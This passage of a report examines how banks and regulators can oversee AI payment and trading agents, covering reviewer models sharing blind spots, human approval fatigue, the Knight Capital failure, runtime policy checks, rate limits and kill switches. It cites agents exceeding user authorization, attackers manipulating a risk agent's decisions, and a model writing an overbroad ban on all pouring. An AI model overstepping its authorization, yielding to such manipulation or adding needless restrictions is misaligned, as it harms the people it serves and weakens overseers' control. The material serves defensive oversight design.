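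Nobody has tested this proposal in the field, but Ren and colleagues suggest two experiments. In the first, the sub-agent would compare the reasons that agents published in a live trading contest with the trades recorded on a blockchain. In the second, researchers would plant faults in a simulated trading history and count how many of the affected decisions the sub-agent found. The results should include a comparison with the deterministic software alone, to show what the language model adds.

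The model might add very little to checks of the rule on second identifiers, since a program can check whether a comparison came before each release. A sub-agent would probably be more useful where the policy calls for judgment, such as whether an unusual pattern of payments should have led the agent to escalate, but its mistakes would also be hardest to spot in those cases.

### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

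A reviewer adds little protection if it fails on the same cases as the agent. Ren and colleagues would build the audit sub-agent on a different model family, because a reviewer that shares the agent's underlying model may share its blind spots. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the failures of two agents using the same model overlapped heavily, which supports this concern.

A reviewer model from another company may still share the weaknesses of the model it reviews. In the manipulation test, models from three developers had F1 scores between 36.6 and 45.5 percent on pump-and-dump schemes, in which traders push up a price together and then sell. Kimi K3 scored 71.4 percent. These scores do not show whether the three weaker models failed on the same records, but they suggest that separately developed models can do poorly on the same kind of case.

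Two unrelated models can also reach the same wrong answer from the same false record. If the sanctions-list service returned the wrong registration number, the payment agent and its reviewer would both find a false match. Only a source that neither had used would reveal the error.

An attacker could also target the reviewer. Ren and colleagues cite tests on teams of trading agents in which attackers manipulated the agent responsible for risk and reversed its decision on at least 95.5 percent of the days when an attack was possible. Having several agents vote did not help once the attackers controlled a majority.

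The bank can measure the overlap by testing the reviewer on the payment agent's own confirmed mistakes. Errors that testers invent may be easier to catch. Suppose the reviewer catches 95 percent of invented errors but only 40 percent of the agent's actual ones. With 20 violations a day, the bank would expect one miss a day from the first figure, but the reviewer would miss 12.

### Regulators' own agents

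Regulators have the same problem of volume. The UK's FCA is exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The system would draw on a billion rows of data a day, alongside supervisors' judgment. The FCA already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering.

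A mistake in a regulator's agent could affect every firm it monitors. If that agent used the same model as a bank's payment agent and the bank's reviewer, all three could miss the same violation, and the bank might take the lack of an alert from the regulator as confirmation that its controls work. The regulator should therefore test its agent on known violations, including ones the firms' own systems missed, and have staff examine a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

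## Human oversight when agents act faster than people

A person who catches an agent's mistake can prevent only the harm that has not happened yet. How much has already happened depends on three quantities:

Exposure = actions per minute × minutes until detection and containment × average harm per action

The payment agent makes about 13.9 decisions a minute, or 625 in 45 minutes. The average harm per action covers both correct and wrong decisions, so it rises when a fault affects a larger share of alerts.

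| Time until containment | Alerts handled | Violations if the fault affects 1 alert in 1,000 | Violations if it affects 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 625 | About 1 | About 63 |
| One day | 20,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 30 days | 600,000 | 600 | 60,000 |

If one flagged supplier in a thousand really is a sanctioned company, the 60,000 violations would include about 60 payments to sanctioned companies.

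### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Speed alone can defeat human review, even when the software is deterministic. On August 1, 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to ordinary code in the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market:

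1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
2. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. On August 1, customer orders with that flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the original ones.

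In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The fault was deterministic, since an order with the same flag would have triggered it on that server every time.

Knight's staff had chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. Staff then tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

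The SEC concluded in its order that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the agency's first case under its rule on controlling the risks of market access (SEC, 2013).

### Why later checks come too late

An audit a month later can establish what the payment agent did at 2:14, but it cannot recover the $48,000 if the supplier has already spent it. Daily sampling shortens the delay but does not remove it. At one violation per thousand alerts, a morning check of 1,000 random alerts from the day before has a 63 percent chance of including at least one violation, but all of that day's violations have already happened. The sample helps prevent the next day's violations only if the bank can find and fix the cause.

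The delay matters much less for actions the bank can undo. If the agent files a case under the wrong category, someone can easily correct it the next day.

### How many alerts people can review

The bank could instead have a person approve every release in advance. If software laid out the evidence, a person might need only four minutes to approve or refuse each release, rather than the ten estimated earlier for a full review of the records. Reviewing all 20,000 alerts would still take about 1,333 hours a day, the work of 167 people on eight-hour shifts. If the agent escalated 5 percent and handled the rest alone, staff would have 1,000 alerts a day, or about 67 hours of work, which nine people could do.

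Nine people can keep three reviewers on duty around the clock. At an average of four minutes per alert, the three can review 1,080 alerts a day. The next table uses a standard queueing model, in which alerts arrive at random and review times vary around that average.

| Share of alerts escalated | Alerts a day | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 800 | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 1,000 | 16 minutes |
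| 5.3% | 1,060 | 70 minutes |
| 5.5% | 1,100 | Keeps growing |

At 5.5 percent, 20 more alerts arrive each day than the reviewers can finish. The backlog reaches 600 after a month and keeps growing until the bank adds staff, escalates fewer alerts or spends less time on each. Waits become long even before alerts exceed the reviewers' capacity, because alerts arrive in bursts and reviewers with little spare time are slow to catch up.

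Spending less time on each alert is the easiest way to clear the backlog and the hardest to notice. If reviewers took three minutes instead of four, they could review 1,440 alerts a day and the backlog would soon disappear. The bank's reports would show the prompt approvals but not the weaker scrutiny. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

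Sending more cases to people can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability *r* falls after *C* reviews:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − *C*))

In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 cases, 60 percent reliable after 45 and 20 percent reliable after 65. On a set of 125 mostly difficult coding actions, escalating every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Escalating only the riskiest 64 percent of actions let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. A reviewer at the bank who spends four minutes on each alert could handle 120 in a shift, so the bank should measure how its own staff's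 accuracy changes over a shift.

### Three kinds of human oversight

A bank can involve people before, during or after the agent's work.

| Mode | What the person sees | When the person can act | What the person can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | One proposed release and the evidence for it | Before the money moves | Nothing needs reversing, because a refusal prevents the payment |
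| Human on the loop | Totals, trends and alarms | While the agent is running, usually after some violations | Only payments the bank has not yet sent |
| Review after the event | Full decision records for a sample of alerts | Hours to months later | The bank's own records, and the money only if the recipient returns it |

A human in the loop gives the best protection against a single irreversible mistake but takes the most staff time for each alert. One person on the loop can watch the totals for all 20,000 alerts, but totals can hide rare violations. Reviewers who work after the event have the fullest evidence, including the receiving bank's statement, which does not yet exist when someone approves the payment. The bank could use all three by having staff approve the riskiest alerts, monitor the agent as a whole and later review a sample of the remaining alerts.

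As Morrison Foerster summarizes the OCC's framework, a human on the loop has the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". Knight's staff barely met that standard, because they could see the positions building up but couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from and had no procedure for stopping the router.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Even with enough time, a reviewer may accept a wrong answer because it looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

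Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. More skilled programmers did better, but people with more experience with AI agents did not.

Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failure the checks had exposed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. This result is worrying for the bank, whose reviewers might see hundreds of correct releases between violations.

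Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered error-free advice scored 84.9 percent. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than trusting bad advice.

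The design of the review task also affects how often people correct errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The bank builds in the same bias if a reviewer can approve a release with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it.

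There is also evidence that experts resist automation bias better. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on familiar work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in college admissions in which arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions had little effect on human decisions. The bank's sanctions analysts may therefore do better than the programmers did, although reviewing 120 similar alerts in a shift is more monotonous than the work of most experts in these studies.

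People may also review an agent's work less well as the agent improves. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI gets better, so they may do worse with a very good system than with a weaker one. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much screened résumés less well.

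### How often people approve agents' requests

The largest body of data on approvals comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous permission request. An outside vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

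Anthropic published these results to support making that automated check the default in its product. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. But if the bank's reviewers did no better, requiring approval for every release would stop only about 3 of the agent's 20 daily violations.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that people grant it more autonomy as they gain experience.

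When people do look at a request, it may not tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. The equivalent for the payment agent would be a request with the text "release payment 48213?" that doesn't show the two registration numbers.

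### Evidence from lending and investment advice

Most of the relevant evidence from finance comes from lending, where people spend much longer on each case. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender to small businesses. An AI model recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and a loan officer then typically met the applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding.

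The model had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans these officers approved, so they were not simply following its suggestions. Yet their changes reduced profit by an average of about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, compared with the estimated profit under the AI's terms. The median effect was close to zero, and officers improved the result in 52 percent of cases. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any losses the officers avoided by refusing bad loans.

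Officers added more value when they used information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They added less when applications were complex, during peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. A bank that ranks its payment reviewers by alerts cleared per hour might see a similar effect.

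Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, found more benefit from human review in a field experiment on loan evaluations. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from the few cases in which people corrected its errors. Showing reviewers the main factors behind a recommendation made their corrections more accurate without making them disagree much more often. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, so a high disagreement rate does not prove that a bank's oversight is good.

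Yang and colleagues studied investment advice at a large German savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over the AI's advice changed the advice but did not lower its average quality. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. The researchers attribute this mainly to emotional trust and found no evidence that customers thought the banker had improved the advice. The extra trust left customers better off here, but it could make people accept bad decisions that a banker had barely examined.

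### Choosing which alerts people see

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that agents should escalate to a person only actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. For the bank, that means ranking alerts by how much harm a wrong release could do and how much of that harm the bank could undo. A large payment to a new foreign supplier should wait for a person to review it. A transfer between two accounts at the same bank, which staff could reverse that afternoon, could go ahead and join the sample for later review.

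The agent should not decide alone what to escalate, because an agent that has overlooked the missing comparison has no reason to escalate the alert. Ordinary software can also escalate alerts based on amount, destination or a missing identifier. Staff should review a random sample of the remaining alerts. Reviewing fifty a day would take about three hours, and staff could wait to do it until the queue is short.

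People may also pay more attention when they have a real choice to make. In Claude Code, users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed but only 3 percent of its permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so these rates do not show that they would catch dangerous ones. Still, a compliance officer might give more thought to a proposed change to the agent's release policy than to the hundredth payment of the day.

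### Delaying settlement

The bank can also give people more time by delaying the payment after the agent approves it. Suppose the bank holds each approved payment for two hours. If staff discover a fault 45 minutes after it begins, they can still cancel every payment it affected. If they take a day to discover it, they can cancel only the last two hours' payments, about 8 percent of the total.

A delay works only if a person or software is checking for faults during that time. It also holds up customers' urgent payments, so the bank could hold large or unusual payments longer than routine ones. A trading firm is less able to use delays, because a trade usually binds the firm as soon as the order executes.

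### Measuring reviewers' attention

The bank can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding test alerts that contain known violations, much as Anthropic's vendor did. Ten a day would take about 40 minutes of staff time and provide 300 results a month. If reviewers refused 240 of them, their catch rate would be 80 percent, with a margin of error of about five points. The bank could also compare results from the start and end of each shift, and would probably detect a decline as large as the one in Anthropic's test.

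The test payments must never move money, and reviewers should not be able to recognize them. The bank should base these payments on the agent's real mistakes, as when testing an AI reviewer. Frequent tests might keep reviewers more alert, in which case the measured rate would apply only while the tests continue.

Scoring reviewers' performance can add to their workload. When a Chinese lender began explicitly counting defaults in its loan officers' evaluations, personal connections impaired their decisions less, but fatigue and complexity impaired them more. Reviewers' test results may therefore be more useful for setting shift lengths and staffing than for ranking individuals.

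Better information can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A bank that copied this method would have to check that the rating models did not make the same mistakes as the agent.

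Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and adding pauses at important points. They also warn that people who only supervise a system gradually lose the skills they need to correct it. The bank could have each analyst investigate a few alerts a day from scratch, without seeing the agent's answer. This would keep the analysts in practice and provide an independent check on the agent.

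### Authority to stop the agent

Knight's experience shows why staff need to know in advance when to stop a system and who may do it. The bank could let the person in charge of each shift suspend the agent without asking a manager, and set a trigger for doing so, such as two confirmed releases without a comparison in one hour. Staff should stop the agent before looking for the cause. Knight looked for the cause first and made the fault worse. Automatic limits can act sooner than a person, but someone still has to decide what to do about faults the limits do not cover.

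People will hesitate to stop the agent if doing so causes serious disruption. A two-hour suspension would leave about 1,667 alerts unhandled. The reviewers can take on only 80 extra alerts a day, so clearing the backlog would take them about three weeks. The bank therefore needs another way to handle these alerts, such as holding the payments and giving them to the repaired agent, and should practice it before an emergency.

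### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval remains valuable for decisions that depend on facts or judgment outside the agent's records. An analyst may know that a supplier has just changed owners, or may find an explanation odd for reasons no rule covers. Kaptein and colleagues accept that a person who sees the whole execution path can exercise judgment that no automatic policy can replicate. Unlike later review, approval can also stop an irreversible payment.

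But Kaptein and colleagues point out that approval can come too late in an agent's path. If the agent has already sent a customer's data to an outside service, refusing the payment will not undo the leak. They regard approval as one step in a larger system, which must decide when to ask a person and what information to show them.

Without that system, approval can shift blame to the reviewer without giving them any real control. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that AI companies tell users to check for mistakes without giving them adequate means to do so. The same could happen inside a bank. After a wrong release, the log would show which analyst approved it, but might not show that the analyst had 90 seconds, could not see the sanctions-list entry and had a target of 40 alerts an hour. The bank chose all three of these conditions.

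An auditor should therefore check the conditions under which an approval was given, as well as whether it was given. The decision record should include what was on the reviewer's screen, how long the alert was open and how many other alerts were waiting. The auditor can compare these with the reviewer's results on test alerts and check whether managers overruled or penalized people who refused releases. Time on screen is only a rough guide, since a reviewer may leave an alert open without reading it.

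It is fair to hold an analyst partly responsible for approving a release that plainly broke the rule if the analyst had the evidence, time and authority to refuse it. If any of these was missing, the auditor should report a failure in the bank's control, even if every release has a signature. In both cases, the bank remains accountable for the payment.

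## Checks and limits applied before an action takes effect

If a bank cannot have people approve every release, it can still have software check each one. A runtime check tests a proposed action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. The bank can put the check between the model's request and the payment system.

### How a runtime check works

When the payment agent asks to release the $48,000 at 2:14, the check runs in five steps:

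1. The checking software intercepts the request before it reaches the payment system.
2. It extracts the details it needs, such as the agent's identity, the action, the supplier and the amount.
3. It tests them against the bank's rules, using records it looks up for itself.
4. It lets the release go ahead, refuses it or holds it for a person.
5. It logs the request, the rule it applied, the version of the policy and the result.

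Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if the agent calls the check itself and could skip it, and enforced if no action can take effect without passing through the check. Only enforced compliance gives the bank a guarantee. Agents often do more than they should when nothing stops them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.5 percent of its runs.

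The check may also crash or lose contact with the sanctions list. Kaptein and colleagues say that where regulation requires guarantees, the only acceptable default is to fail closed, blocking every action until the check works again. Under this default, a ten-minute outage would delay about 139 of the bank's alerts.

Such a check is ordinary deterministic software, so an auditor can test it in much the same way as the sanctions filter. The agent is still unpredictable, but for any rule the check fully enforces, the auditor no longer needs it to behave consistently.

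### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Kaptein and colleagues define each policy *j* as a function with four inputs:

*πⱼ*(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*) → a number from 0 to 1

- *A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose.
- *P* is the execution path so far.
- *s* is the proposed action.
- *Σ* is the state of the organization, such as which agents have read which restricted files.

The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy, which is 0 or 1 for most rules. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor with the stored inputs can recalculate any decision.

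Banks that advise on mergers must keep confidential deal details from their traders, a separation called an information barrier. If an agent on the advisory side may both read deal files and email the trading desk, the function needs the path to check whether the agent read those files before emailing.

| Step | Ordinary access control | Check that uses the path |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the trading desk about a meeting | Allows it | Allows it |
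| The agent reads the file on a pending merger | Allows it | Allows it, and records that the agent has seen deal data |
| The agent emails the trading desk again | Allows it | Blocks it |

Access control usually depends only on who is acting and the type of action. In the paper's notation, it returns 0 if the type is on the agent's permitted list and 1 otherwise, so both emails get the same result. The bank could withdraw one of the two permissions, but would then lose the harmless uses too.

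A prompt can describe the forbidden sequence, but like any instruction to the model, it cannot block the email.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) is stricter and never lets one agent have both access to sensitive data and the means to communicate externally. Its software checks a policy for such combinations before anyone uses the policy. In a banking example with 11 capabilities, the software classified all 55 pairs, prohibited nine and confirmed that all six of the bank's workflows were still possible. This approach may suit a bank that can divide the work among several agents.

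If the work is divided between agents, one that has read the deal file could pass details to another that sends the email, and neither agent's path would contain both steps. The check can detect this only if the shared state, *Σ*, records what the first agent read and what it passed on.

The barrier rule is also crude. It blocks even an email about lunch, because the check tests whether the agent has read the file, not whether the message reveals anything from it. A bank might prefer to escalate such emails.

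To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that an action violates at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π₁*)(1 − *π₂*)(1 − *π₃*)…

The bank then chooses the values of *v* at which it pauses or blocks an action. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.4, so a bank that keeps adding cautious policies could block actions that no single policy would have stopped.

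The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops the product the paper uses as an example. That product's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has calibrated them against real violations, so a bank cannot read a score of 0.7 as a 70 percent chance of a violation.

### Three ways to write a policy

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider its plan. Having the model reconsider leaves the decision to the model, so a bank should not use that response for a rule it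 has to guarantee.

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, puts the rules in a structured file that both people and software can read. The file also lists the evidence to keep, who approved any exception and when the exception expires. One example covers an agent that makes UK payments:

- It may pay up to £2,000 to an existing recipient if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.7, the device is trusted and there is no sanctions match.
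- It must escalate a payment if the risk score is 0.7 or more, if a new recipient would get £1,000 or more, or if the recipient's name partly matches a sanctions list.
- It must refuse if the customer has failed identity checks or the recipient is under sanctions.

None of these rules covers a £5,000 payment to an existing recipient with no warning signs. The rules also overlap, because a mismatch in the customer's location requires escalation even when the payment meets every condition for approval. Mavračić presents the rules as a selection, so others may settle these cases, but any bank that writes such a list needs a default action and an order of priority among its rules.

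*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that denies anything no rule permits and uses explicit precedence between rules to resolve conflicts. Its deontic rules cover what an agent may, must and must not do, and its dispensations waive a duty in certain cases.

In the payments example, the agent may not make a high-value payment by itself, but approval from the treasury department overrides the ban. An approved payment creates a duty to file a report with the US Treasury within 15 days, unless the customer is exempt. The system can guarantee that the duty is created but not that the agent will file, so after that it can only track the deadline. The limit on unsupervised payments is part of the policy, so raising it is a recorded policy change.

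The AgentSpec format would be enough for the rule on second identifiers. Deontic rules are worth the extra work when one action creates a later duty. A Policy Card could be the document that compliance staff approve. Mavračić also suggests that agents could read and enforce their own cards, but that compliance would be voluntary, so the bank would still need separate software to apply the rules.

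### One payment rule in pseudocode

The bank's rule on second identifiers might look like this, with the check ending at the first BLOCK, ESCALATE or ALLOW it reaches:

```
WHEN the agent asks to release a payment:

    IF this payment has already been released:
        BLOCK "duplicate"

IF the alert was for a name match:
        entries = search the sanctions list for the supplier's name
        IF the search failed or the list is over a day old:
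            ESCALATE "no current list"
        IF there are no entries:
            ESCALATE "filter and list disagree"
        FOR EACH entry:
            IF the entry or the supplier has no registration number:
                ESCALATE "no second identifier"
            IF the two numbers match:
                ESCALATE "possible sanctioned company"

    ALLOW this payment once
```

At 2:14 the software would find one entry with a different registration number and allow the payment. It would do so even if the agent had skipped its own search, because the software compares the numbers itself. The 20 releases a day that now go unchecked would count as checked, provided the bank words its policy to accept the software's comparison.

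The bank could instead have the software check the execution path for the agent's search. That would be simpler, but it would only confirm that the agent had searched, and the agent might have misread the result.

Whoever writes the code has to settle questions that the written policy left open, such as how old the list may be and whether registration numbers 012345 and 12345 are the same. Compliance staff should make these decisions, because each one changes which payments go out.

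### A model that proposes but cannot authorize

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) gives the model no power to act. The model can only fill in a structured proposal, with fields such as the action, asset, amount and recipient. Separate deterministic software checks the proposal against the agent's mandate, the current policy and any required approvals, then either refuses it with a reason code or issues a signed authorization.

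The payment system makes its own check before it acts. It executes a proposal only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The authorization is genuine.
- It matches the proposal exactly.
- It has not expired.
- Nobody has used it before.

If the amount or the recipient changes after approval, the authorization no longer matches and the payment fails. The model can still write an explanation, but the explanation has no effect on the decision. Mao and colleagues use a similar division in their software for developing trading strategies. One stage proposes the next step, and the system makes the change only if a guard approves it.

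Gong and colleagues compared three designs on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. The direct design let the agent act without an independent check. The prompted design ran common checks in the same software that managed the agent.

| Design | Unauthorized actions accepted | Valid actions accepted | Failed deliveries wrongly marked complete |
|---|---|---|---|
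| Direct | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Prompted | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Separated | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but little more. No language model took part, so the 20 failures do not measure how often a prompted model disobeys. The 36 unauthorized actions were nine scenarios repeated in four areas of finance, and the researchers had built the separated design to check exactly what those scenarios varied. Eight valid cases are too few to detect false blocks reliably, since a design that wrongly refused one valid action in ten would still approve all eight 43 percent of the time.

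### Limits on value and rate

An agent can take too many actions even if each one satisfies every rule about its content. Trading firms have used automatic limits to guard against this for years, and European rules require several of them. Most of these limits have an equivalent for payments.

| Limit in algorithmic trading | What it prevents | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price | An order at an absurd price | Reject a release if the amount differs from the customer's instruction |
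| Maximum order value | One very large mistake | Require approval above a set amount |
| Position limit | Small orders that add up | Cap the total paid to one supplier in a day |
| Throttle on orders or messages | A program stuck in a loop | Cap the number of releases per hour |

The bank needs several limits because each one leaves some risk uncovered. Suppose two-thirds of alerts end in a release, or about 556 releases an hour, and the bank sets limits of 700 releases an hour and $50,000 per payment. Together these limits still allow up to $35 million in payments an hour, so the bank might also limit the total dollar amount released each hour.

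*SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that make purchases and payments, explains that such limits are hard to set because ones that are too loose let large unauthorized payments through and ones that are too tight keep the agent from doing its job. A bank can start by using its past activity to set each limit a little above the level of its busiest normal hour.

A rate limit cannot detect a fault that leaves the rate unchanged. If the agent skipped the comparison once in a thousand alerts, it would still make about 556 releases an hour.

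### Circuit breakers and shutdown functions

A circuit breaker suspends activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous close, except late in the day. Inside a trading firm, a throttle can similarly disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated person turns it back on.

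The payment agent's breaker could track how many of the last 100 alerts ended in a release. The agent would handle 100 alerts in about seven minutes and typically release 67 payments. Suppose the breaker trips at 85 releases, which would rarely happen by chance. If a fault made the agent release everything, the breaker would trip after about 55 alerts, or four minutes. By then, the agent would have released about 18 payments that it should have held or escalated.

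A shutdown function, often called a kill switch, lets a person or a program stop the agent at once. It must remove the agent's ability to act, because an instruction to stop is just more text for the model to interpret. The simplest way to do this is to have the payment system reject all requests from the agent's account. The bank can also withdraw only the tool that releases payments, so that the agent can still put payments on hold.

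Gong and colleagues add that a bank's policy has to settle how long a shutdown takes to reach every system and what happens to authorizations the bank has already issued. If an authorization remains valid for ten minutes and the payment system does not check a list of cancelled ones, the agent could still use it after the shutdown.

### Orders and payments left unfinished

Stopping an agent doesn't finish or reverse what it had started. Suppose a trading agent has ordered 1,000 shares and the exchange has filled 600 when the firm cancels the order. The firm still owns those 600 shares and may own more, because the exchange can fill another part of the order before the cancellation arrives. Staff have to wait for the exchange's confirmation to know how many shares the firm owns.

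The agent may also have completed only half of a plan. If it had bought the shares but not yet sold the futures meant to offset a fall in their price, the shutdown would leave the firm exposed. A person or a simpler program therefore needs to be able to place orders that reduce the position, which would be impossible if the shutdown blocked all of the firm's orders.

For a payment, the right response depends on how far it had gone.

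| State when the agent stopped | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| The agent had asked for a release, but the check had not finished | Discard the request and have someone handle the alert again |
| The check had allowed the release, but the payment had not gone out | Cancel the authorization |
| The payment was in a holding period | Freeze it and check it again |
| The payment had gone out, but no reply had come back | Look it up by its reference number before trying again, to avoid paying twice |
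| The money had arrived, but the ledger did not show it | Correct the ledger from the receiving bank's confirmation |

Usually only two or three alerts are in progress at once, so most of the affected payments would be in the holding period. If the bank held every release for two hours, about 1,100 payments would be waiting when the agent stopped.

Some cases will remain unresolved for days. Gong and colleagues' design keeps each one open and records its age, its escalation deadline and the name of the person who can write it off. Their cases covered a single period, so they do not show how quickly a real backlog would clear.

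Facts can also change between the check and the payment, for example if the government updates the sanctions list. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies guards that look for such changes just before an action takes effect. As its title suggests, many changes do not make the action wrong. The bank should therefore stop a held payment if the new list contains a name like the supplier's, not whenever the list changes.

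### Legal standards that software cannot decide

Many legal duties are harder to translate into code than a rule about registration numbers. Gong and colleagues leave several legal questions out of their design, including whether an investment suits a client, whether a broker got the best available result for an order, and whether a pattern of trades amounts to market abuse. The answers often depend on comparisons or on later events. For example, a check could refuse any order priced more than 1 percent worse than the best quote, but an order that passed might still fail the legal standard.

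Even rules that look simple can be incomplete. US sanctions also cover companies in which sanctioned parties together own at least 50 percent, even if the companies themselves are not listed. The pseudocode would allow a payment to such a company. The bank could add ownership data, but those data are often out of date or missing.

Vague instructions tend to produce rules that are too broad. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for a household robot from general safety guidelines. The model turned a guideline against pouring liquids in ways that cause "unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

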